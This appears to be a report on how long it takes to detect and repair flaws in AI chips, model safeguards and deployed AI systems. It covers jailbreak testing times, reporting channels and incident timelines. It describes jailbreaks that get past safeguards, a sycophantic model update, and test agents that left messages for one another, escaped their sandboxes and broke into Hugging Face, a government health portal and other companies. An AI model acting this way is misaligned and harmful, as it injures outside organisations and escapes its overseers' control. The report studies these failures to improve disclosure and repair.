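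The flaw reduced the yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. In late August, Nvidia told investors that it had changed one of Blackwell's masks to improve the yield. The company planned to increase production in the fourth quarter (TechPowerUp, 2024). To meet demand, it also had to produce some of the low-yielding version, which reduced its profit margins. On October 23, Huang told a press conference that the flaw was entirely Nvidia's responsibility and that the chip had been functional (Hsiao, *Nvidia takes full Blackwell delay accountability*). By then, the corrected version was about to enter mass production (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang admits AI chip design flaw was '100% Nvidia's fault'*).

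Huang's statement came about twelve weeks after the first news reports, but the repair may have taken longer. TSMC presumably noticed the flaw before journalists heard of it, and the press accounts don't give a date. The case is also weak evidence of how quickly chipmakers find subtler errors. Factories test their chips and count the failures, so a flaw that ruins many chips is hard to miss. An error that lets every chip pass and then causes a wrong answer once a month would not affect the yield.

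### Three security flaws with known dates

Delays are easier to measure for security flaws, because the researchers who find them often publish the date they told the manufacturer. Three cases from the past few years show how much the delay depends on who has to act.

| Flaw | Reported | First remedy | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftoverLocals | September 2023 | December 2023 or later, depending on the manufacturer | GPU makers, device makers and users |
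| Nvidia Container Toolkit | September 1, 2024 | September 26, 2024, but incomplete | Nvidia and server operators |
| GPUHammer | January 15, 2025 | July 9, 2025, as advice to owners | Owners of the GPUs |

LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination, could let one program read data that another had left in the GPU's local memory, including parts of a chatbot's answers. The security firm Trail of Bits reported it in September 2023 through CERT/CC, which coordinates such reports, and made it public on January 16, 2024. No single company could fix it for everyone. Imagination had supplied a fix to its customers in December. Apple had corrected its newest processors, the A17 and M3, but a MacBook with the older M2 was still vulnerable when the researchers retested it in January. AMD planned to offer a protective mode starting in March, but left it off by default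 because it stops programs from running on the GPU at the same time, which can waste capacity. The fix took about three months for some devices and at least six for others.

The Container Toolkit is Nvidia software that gives containers, which are isolated packages of software, access to a GPU. Cloud companies rely on containers to keep customers apart, and the flaw could let a malicious container take control of the whole server. The security firm Wiz reported it on September 1, 2024, and Nvidia released a patch 25 days later. Attackers could still get around the patch until Nvidia released another update in February 2025. This was the fastest of the three repairs if measured to the first patch, but a working fix took more than five months, and operators who had installed the first patch promptly were still exposed for most of that time. The updates had no notable effect on speed or memory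 use, but operators had to install both.

Researchers at the University of Toronto showed that GPUHammer, an attack that changes bits in a GPU's memory, could make an AI model almost useless by changing a single bit. They demonstrated it on Nvidia's A6000 and told the company on January 15, 2025. Nvidia published a notice 175 days later recommending that users switch on ECC memory protection. The A6000 already had this feature, so owners could have used it from the first day if they had known about the danger. The researchers found that ECC slowed AI models on this GPU by up to 10% and took up 3 of its 48 gigabytes of memory. ECC reduces the danger but doesn't fix the weakness in the memory chips.

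Manufacturers' bulletins are much less helpful for measuring these delays. AMD's bulletin index, *Security is a Priority*, lists two dates for each bulletin, apparently those of publication and the latest update. For a flaw in SEV-SNP, a feature that protects virtual machines, these are April 14 and May 12, 2026. The four weeks between them aren't the repair time, because neither date shows when AMD learned of the flaw. The flaws' reference numbers are only a rough guide to when that was. One flaw that AMD published in May 2026 has a number beginning with 2024, so AMD may have known about it for well over a year, but companies can reserve these numbers in batches before they have flaws to assign them to.

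## How long does it take testers to find a weakness in a model's safeguards, and developers to close it?

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they add filters and monitoring to catch what the training misses. A jailbreak is a way around these safeguards. In tests by the UK government, experts have taken between ten minutes and just over seven hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Developers have blocked some reported jailbreaks within weeks, but in the best-documented case the testers kept finding new ones.

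### Hours to the first jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems since 2023. In its safeguard tests, experts pose as attackers and record how much working time they need to find a universal jailbreak. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they have found one in every system they tested. The answers they obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

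Universal jailbreaks matter most because serious misuse takes many exchanges with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report, says a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. An attacker who needed a new trick for every step would have to do far more work.

The time needed to find a weakness depends on the testers' experience and access as well as on the safeguards. OpenAI notes that people who test several of its models carry their knowledge and techniques from one launch to the next, so they can find a weakness in a later model quickly even if its safeguards are better. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave UK AISI the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the AI monitor that judges conversations, and live readings from its filters. Real attackers have none of this and would presumably take longer. UK AISI also expects a novice to need far more time than its experts.

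On the other hand, a popular model has many attackers, who can keep trying for months, and only one of them has to succeed and publish the method. Seven hours of expert effort therefore does not predict how long the safeguards will hold after release.

### One success is a small sample

The time to a first success depends heavily on luck. If a tester has the same chance of success in every hour of work and first succeeds after seven hours, the true average time to success could be anything from about 2 to about 275 hours, with 95% confidence. Very large differences between models are still informative. If two models were equally hard to jailbreak, luck would make the second take at least 40 times as long as the first only about one time in 41, and at least 10 times as long about one time in 11.

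Finding one weakness also reveals little about how many remain. In a hypothetical example, one model has a single weakness, which takes testers an average of seven hours to find. Another has 100 weaknesses, each of which would take an average of 700 hours to find by itself. Testers will need an average of seven hours to find the first weakness in either model. After developers fix it, the first model has none left, but testers of the second will need only about 7.1 hours on average to find another. The time to find the next weakness after a fix is therefore a much better indication of how many remain than the time to find the first.

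Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, all using publicly available techniques.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The table combines figures from UK AISI's report, OpenAI's system cards and *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies about his team's work at AISI.

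| What the institute tested | Type of misuse | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier of two models released six months apart | Biological | 10 minutes |
| The later of the two | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | Biological | About 30 minutes to 5 hours |
| One model, on its best-defended topic | Biological | About 5 hours |
| The same model, on other topics | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
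| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 | Cyber | Often a matter of hours, in every round |

The first two rows show the institute's best-known result, a roughly 40-fold rise in effort. The tester only had to find and apply a public jailbreak for the earlier model, but needed a new one for the later model. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. UK AISI links the progress to extra layers of defense, including real-time monitoring, and to developers' efforts to find and fix jailbreaks quickly.

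However, the institute doesn't name the two models or say whether the same company made both. Recent models from different developers varied about tenfold, so part of the 40-fold rise may reflect differences between companies rather than improvement over time. Both tests were also about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas.

Safeguards for other kinds of request are often much weaker, because developers build some filters for only one type of misuse. UK AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. OpenAI reported that its monitoring for GPT-5.6 caught 95% of the biological cases and 81% of the cyber cases in a deliberately difficult test set.

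Davies says the improvements have come mainly from companies' spending and effort, not from models becoming more intelligent. The institute compared models' scores on a standard test of ability with their resistance to attack in a public competition. Ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

The attackers are improving as well. Davies, who calls attack time "a pretty rough metric," says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders have made progress. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of human effort will become a less useful measure as testers automate more of the search.

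Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the hardest to protect. Users can cheaply remove the refusals that a developer trained into the model, and can switch off any separate filters. The developer can't repair copies that other people already hold, so weaknesses in those copies stay open indefinitely.

### Repairs to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

UK AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to OpenAI's system card for the model. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including long tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute couldn't check whether the final fix worked.

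OpenAI reports that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that other outside testers had found and confirmed. This is some evidence that the safeguards improved, but not that they stopped the institute's attack. GPT-5.5 was already available in ChatGPT when The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported the institute's findings, so customers were using a model whose last repair the institute had been unable to verify.

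UK AISI tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI and trying again after OpenAI changed the safeguards. It found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and these did not seem to reduce the model's performance on public tests of offensive cyber skills. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate each reported jailbreak, but UK AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

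Four private organizations also tested GPT-5.6, starting on June 3, 2026. OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found before it launched the model, and it published the system card on July 9. If the testers reported nothing before June 3, each mitigation took at most 36 days. Some may have taken only hours, but OpenAI doesn't give the dates of individual reports and mitigations.

An earlier collaboration is even harder to time. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) summarizes OpenAI's update on its work with the two governments' testing institutes but doesn't date any repair. OpenAI set up special versions for testing and measured changes to its monitoring against universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found.

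### Blocking one attack or the whole class

A developer can often stop a reported jailbreak by training a filter to recognize it. It is harder to stop every attack that exploits the same weakness, including versions nobody has tried yet.

OpenAI's automated search for attacks on GPT-5.6 found a universal jailbreak that let the model complete 10% of the tasks in a set of cybersecurity tests while its safeguards were running. After further repairs, that jailbreak no longer worked, but the institute found other universal jailbreaks in every round of its own testing.

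To check whether a repair stops a whole class of attacks, a developer can measure how long skilled testers take to find a related attack on the repaired system. If the time rises from six hours to sixty, the repair has probably done more than block one method. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the hours for each round, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5.6 became harder to jailbreak over the rounds.

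OpenAI has since reported that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model. The share of requests that got through therefore fell by about four-fifths. OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing to check that old fixes still work.

These checks are useful, but a refusal rate on a developer's own tests can't be converted into the hours an expert would need to get past the safeguards. An attacker can also look for a method the tests don't cover. UK AISI doesn't appear to have published a time to first jailbreak for Astra or any other model since GPT-5.6.

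### Three weeks without Fable 5

In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led to the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released to the public. Anthropic had also just released Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
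| June 12 | The US government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| June 26 | The government approves Mythos 5's return for some US organizations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said in a statement that it received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, without specific details of the government's concern (quoted in Willison, 2026). The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it blocked all users.

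Anthropic argues that the jailbreak was minor. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It says the technique exposed only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's filters block as a precaution. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion because it wanted its product back on sale, but other researchers could check the comparison by running the same requests on the other models.

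To fix the weakness, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If exactly 1% of attempts succeeded, independently of one another, an attacker would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of getting through. Anthropic says that even a successful attempt might not produce an answer detailed enough to help with an attack. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

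The new filter also blocks more innocent requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic had already built a wide "safety margin" into Fable 5 by blocking many requests that were probably harmless, so an attacker who gets slightly past the filters may reach only harmless material. A wider margin can protect against attacks that nobody has reported, which a filter for one technique can't be relied on to do, but it also blocks more harmless requests from customers.

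The 19 days between the suspension and Fable 5's return include the government's review as well as the engineering. Anthropic doesn't say when it first received Amazon's report or when the new filter was ready, so the 19 days don't show how long the repair took. The suspension itself was a very fast temporary mitigation because it stopped all use of the model, including misuse, but it also cut off every legitimate user over a jailbreak that Anthropic considers minor.

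Anthropic said on June 30 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The announcement doesn't give the number of hours testers had spent looking, so readers can't calculate even the simple 3/t limit on the rate at which testers might find one. The model had also been available to the public for only three days.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

Developers and governments had no common scale for deciding which jailbreaks needed an urgent response. After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft scale and asked for criticism. It had worked on the draft with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The levels run from CJS-0, "Informational," to CJS-4, "Critical," according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards*. CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. The rating depends on four criteria:

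- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people can find or obtain it

Under the first criterion, a jailbreak can become less serious without any repair. IT Brief New Zealand describes Anthropic's example of a software flaw that is now public. Help in finding the flaw would have given an attacker a major advantage before it was public, but gives none now that ordinary scanners can find it. The reasoning is sensible, but it means a developer's list of serious open jailbreaks could shrink while its safeguards stay the same.

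Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks immediately after confirming their severity. The promise doesn't cover the time needed to confirm severity, which could be the slowest part if the company and the person reporting the jailbreak disagree. Anthropic is also creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

### Where can a finder send a report?

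Developers can take longer to fix a flaw when outsiders have no way to report it. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 96 of them (36%) had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 48 (18%) mentioned flaws specific to AI.

Even policies that covered such flaws seldom accepted jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues found jailbreaking in scope only 27% of the time, compared with 71% for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads. Companies were most willing to accept flaws that resembled ordinary security problems, such as unauthorized access to data. The sample included many makers of AI applications as well as the companies that train the leading models, so the percentages aren't specific to the largest developers.

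Barton-Cooper and Gleave looked at those developers in August 2026 and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered definite ways to report jailbreaks. Both companies ran bug bounties, which paid researchers for finding jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers had to be accepted into the program and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic grades submissions with an internal rubric and decides on payment at its own discretion.

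These agreements can slow repairs at other companies. A jailbreak that works on one developer's model may work on a rival's, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the agreements don't clearly allow a researcher to warn the rival. The rival then has to discover the weakness independently, perhaps after an attacker has. Some secrecy is useful, because publishing a jailbreak before a repair is ready would help attackers. In traditional software security, researchers therefore keep a flaw secret for a limited period, often a few months, but can tell other affected companies in private.

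Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs. SpaceXAI directed reports about its models to an email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply. Ten months later, no person had acknowledged his report or given him a date for a repair.

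Google says that disclosure programs are the wrong solution because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts." It relies instead on feedback buttons and forms in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found no way to describe a jailbreak method and no assurance that anyone would act. They also dispute Google's reasoning, because some techniques can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

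UK AISI kept finding new jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which supports Google's point about lasting repairs. But even when a problem takes years to solve, a company can block some dangerous examples of it within a week if it hears about them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave aren't neutral either, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, and both men have been frustrated when reporting flaws. Still, their description of the missing reporting channels is specific enough for the companies to correct if it is wrong.

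Anthropic's new program for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is much more open than the company's bounty program. It runs on HackerOne, a website that handles vulnerability reports for many companies. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a nondisclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish the finding after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. However, the program pays nothing and covers only one type of misuse in one model.

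The flaw-reporting project FLARE-AI found that even experienced researchers were unsure where to send reports. In July 2026, it released an open-source tool that sends reports into the process run by CERT/CC, the organization that coordinated the response to the LeftoverLocals flaw in GPUs. The tool could save researchers from looking up the right address at each company and help a report reach every affected developer. It can't make developers act, and some LeftoverLocals repairs were slow even with CERT/CC's help.

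### The missing repair times

No major developer appears to publish regular figures on how long it takes to fix jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organization to collect reports and publish, for each model, the number of jailbreaks, their severity and how long they took to fix. They say policymakers and the public currently can't see how quickly companies respond.

A developer could publish repair times without revealing how a jailbreak works. For each jailbreak, it could give the date of the report, the date when a repair reached all users, and the result of a later test by someone outside the company. The figures would have to include jailbreaks that haven't been fixed. The developer would also need to state whether it had blocked one attack or made the whole class of attacks harder, because a company that blocks each reported jailbreak in a day could have an excellent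 average repair time while testers keep finding new ones every few hours.

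## How quickly are faults noticed and corrected once an AI system is in use?

A company can often stop an AI system's misbehavior within hours or days of learning about it, but noticing it usually takes longer. In the dated cases below, detection took from three days to about three months, and in two of them the public learned of the problem several weeks after that.

| Case | First effect to detection | Detection to fix or containment | Detection to public disclosure |
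|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025 | 3 days | 2 days | At most 2 days |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers, August 2025 | Not published | 30 days after first effect, 44 on all platforms | 43 days after first effect |
| Corrupted Claude answers, August 2025 | Not published | 8 days after first effect | 23 days after first effect |
| Compiler fault affecting Claude, August 2025 | Not published | 10 to 18 days after first effect | 23 days after first effect |
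| Claude Code memory fault, March 2026 | Not published | 15 days after first effect | 28 days after first effect |
| Gemini breaches, May 2026 | 2 to 3 months, until Google was told | Not published | About 7 weeks |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Up to 54 days | Not published | At least 43 days |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | 9 days | Begun the same day, finished 9 days later | 1 day |
| Agents in a UK government test, July 2026 | 3 days | About 1 hour | 7 days |

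### The flattering update to ChatGPT

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear to the company by Sunday. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours to do without causing new problems. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that OpenAI published a statement about the update on its website on April 29.

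The scale of use helps explain the speed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, and the update changed the model's manner in all kinds of conversation, so complaints arrived at once. OpenAI also still had the old model and could restore it without first working out which part of the training had gone wrong.

Before release, the updated model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the technical name for this kind of flattery, although its researchers were already studying related problems. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' ratings instead.

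Those ratings were a poor check for sycophancy. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy under control. The trial with real users also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that training has pushed toward pleasing people will tend to do well on such a test, so a longer trial of the same kind might well have missed the problem too. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over bad behavior even when the ratings are good.

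### Three Claude faults that looked like noise

Anthropic took longer to deal with three faults in the software that serves its Claude models, partly because the first initially affected few users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces that fault to August 5, when 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model started going to servers configured for much longer inputs. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour.

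Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell these complaints from the usual ones. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 1% of normal answers draw a complaint, compared with 5% of answers from the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall complaint rate rises from 1% to 1.03%, which would be hard to notice. If 16% do, it rises to 1.64%.

The complaints were also contradictory. If a user's first message went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. On Google's cloud service, the fault affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests.

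Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, as two more faults were appearing. On August 25 it misconfigured some servers that run on Google's TPU chips, so Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Engineers reversed that change on September 2 and deployed a fix for the misdirected requests on September 4, but that fix didn't reach every outside platform until September 18.

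The third fault was in a compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip, and it had a longer history. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable next token (a word or part of a word) when generating an answer. Different parts of the calculation used numbers of different precision, so they could give different results for which token was most probable. Engineers added a workaround.

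In late August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the precision problem properly and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. The workaround had also been hiding a fault in the approximate search that the software used to find the most likely tokens quickly. The compiler's version of that search sometimes returned completely wrong results. The repair therefore let this second fault reach users, at least eight months after the workaround began to hide it.

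This fault was very hard to reproduce because it appeared only with certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together, and could change depending on whether engineers had debugging tools on. Anthropic reversed the change for its Haiku 3.5 model on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12, after noticing more complaints. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. It then switched to an exact search, which avoids the faulty operation. When it published its account, Anthropic was still working with the compiler's developers to repair the compiler itself.

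Anthropic's own tests had missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches the right answer. Privacy rules also slowed the search. They protect users by limiting engineers' access to conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, but this kept engineers from the examples they most needed.

### The same difficulty a few months later

In spring 2026, Anthropic traced a new wave of complaints to three separate changes in Claude Code and related products. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives these dates.

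| Change | Introduced | Corrected | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to save time | March 4 | April 7 | 34 days |
| A fault that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | 15 days |
| An instruction to write shorter answers | April 16 | April 20 | 4 days |

The longest-lasting of these was a deliberate reduction in reasoning, not a hidden fault. Anthropic told users about the change, then changed its mind when they objected. The 34 days are how long the company took to accept that it had made a bad tradeoff.

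A programming error caused the deletion of Claude's reasoning. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Instead, the software cleared it on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had started. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments made the error hard to see on the company's own machines, and engineers took over a week to find the cause.

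Anthropic caught the third problem, an instruction in the system prompt, fastest because it was already investigating. Engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests than they had before release. One test showed a 3% drop in performance, and they withdrew the instruction at once.

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on its live systems. But in 2026 it again struggled to distinguish early complaints from normal variation, and its tests did not at first reproduce the problems. The comparison is slightly unfair because the 2026 faults were in the products built around the model, and the servers were working properly. In both years, though, users noticed the problems before Anthropic's tests detected them.

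### A three-day problem contained in an hour

User complaints can't reveal a fault that occurs when there are no users. Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during tests, when AI agents acted against real organizations that had no part in the test, and someone had to notice them from computer records.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents had to attack a simulated network and could use the real internet to download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the simulation and took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. The institute's staff ended every run and isolated the machines on July 28, within an hour of the first alert. The institute found no resulting harm.

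But the actions had begun on July 25, so agents had up to three days before anyone at the institute noticed. General security monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and has since decided to introduce some. The response was easier because AISI was dealing with one experiment on machines it controlled.

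### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

Between July 11 and July 13, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day, according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

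OpenAI discovered the connection to Hugging Face while investigating attacks by agents on its own internal systems. A monitoring tool flagged the agents' unusual activity on July 19. On July 20, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had collected, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI told the public on July 21. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's own systems, the discovery might have taken longer, or it might have come from Hugging Face, which had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation.

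Nine days is the lag for the intrusion itself. The behavior behind it was older, and people at OpenAI had seen parts of it.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team notices agents leaving messages for one another and getting onto the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide the test can continue |
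| July 5 | A second alert leads staff to take the compromised software offline |
| July 7 | Testing resumes after repairs |
| July 8 | Agents get onto the internet again |

An internal team at OpenAI saw the behavior almost as it happened, but the company took about eight weeks, counting from late May, to connect it with an attack on another company. OpenAI explains that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand in early July how significant the agents' messages were. Detection is hard to date when one team has the evidence and another has the authority to act on it. Axios judged in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

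The July repairs failed within days of the tests resuming. OpenAI had blocked the weakness it knew about, but agents used a different, previously unknown one. Jailbreak testers got past the repairs to GPT-5.6's safeguards in much the same way.

Containment took longer at OpenAI than at the UK institute. OpenAI stopped the test on July 20 and halted all training and use of the research model mainly responsible on July 25. On July 29 it found and shut down one more version from the same family. Most of these dates come from OpenAI's own account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked two outside research groups to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, not the earlier warnings or the response.

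### Found in August, reported in September

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending breached an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. The breach was both discovered and disclosed late, for different reasons. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to reconstruct what happened afterward.

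| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 (June 18 in the US) | The agent gets into the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the breach |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| September 11 | The agency's staff see the email |
| September 15 | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
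| September 24 | The government announces it |

An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government health portal took up to 54 days to discover. OpenAI found it only by going back through records of billions of agent runs. The Australian government hadn't noticed the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why.

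OpenAI then took at least 29 more days to tell the agency. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts," according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, because a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. But the agent had found a way to make the server execute instructions without a password, and anyone else who discovered it could have used it too. OpenAI could have sent a short warning about the portal in August and the full explanation later.

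The email went to a public mailbox for security tips, where it sat unread for almost 36 hours. The agency then took four days, including a weekend, to confirm the problem. So the government added some delay, though far less than OpenAI had. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on September 28, OpenAI apologized for the agents' actions and for its handling of the response.

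A second set of incidents shows how much disclosure depends on company policy. Irregular, a firm that tests models for several developers, had mistakenly left a test connected to the internet, and models from four developers attacked real websites. Irregular notified OpenAI on July 29, and OpenAI (2026) published an account six days later. Google also heard about the incidents in late July. Its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but the public learned of this only on September 18, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported it, according to Business Standard's *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

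This delay was different from the one in Australia because Google says it made sure that the three companies knew. The people who could repair the websites had been told, but other developers and the public had not heard about Gemini's part. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need for an announcement because it believed its safety checks had worked as intended and the model had stopped by itself. That may describe the model's behavior fairly, but the model had already got into protected systems before it stopped.

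### Recalls of medical devices and driverless cars

Makers of medical devices and cars have less choice about disclosing faults, because US regulators publish recalls. For software, a recall often means an update rather than a return of the product.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized by November 2024. Sixty of the devices accounted for 182 recalls, and about 43% of these came within a year of authorization. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause.

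The early peak suggests that ordinary use soon exposes problems that testing before authorization missed. The peak is probably somewhat exaggerated, because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. The time from authorization to recall also doesn't measure how long a fault took to detect, because the company may have introduced it in a later update or known about it for months before the recall. The lack of recalls for the other 890 devices doesn't show that they work well, since some may have had few users.

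In September 2025, a video showed one of Waymo's driverless cars passing a stopped school bus in Atlanta. US drivers must generally stop when a school bus is letting children on or off. The federal road-safety regulator opened an investigation in October, and Waymo had updated the software across its fleet by November 17, roughly two months after the incident. In December, it filed a formal recall covering about 3,000 vehicles, which already had the update.

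Waymo's first fix did not stop its cars from passing stopped school buses. In November, the school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras, told the company that violations had continued after it reported software changes. The district recorded more violations after the recall, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation. From Waymo's records alone, the repair would have appeared to take about two months. The cameras provided an independent check on whether the repair had worked, and few owners of AI systems have a comparable one.

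### Which clock does the law start?

Developers of AI models are beginning to face reporting deadlines too. The laws start their clocks at different moments.

| Rule | Deadline | Clock starts when | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider becomes aware of the incident | High-risk duties start on December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system |
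| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The Act names no exact moment | Since August 2, 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident | Since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred | From January 1, 2027 |

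For general-purpose models, a voluntary EU code of practice defines "without undue delay" by setting limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The wording for New York follows the governor's announcement when she signed the bill.

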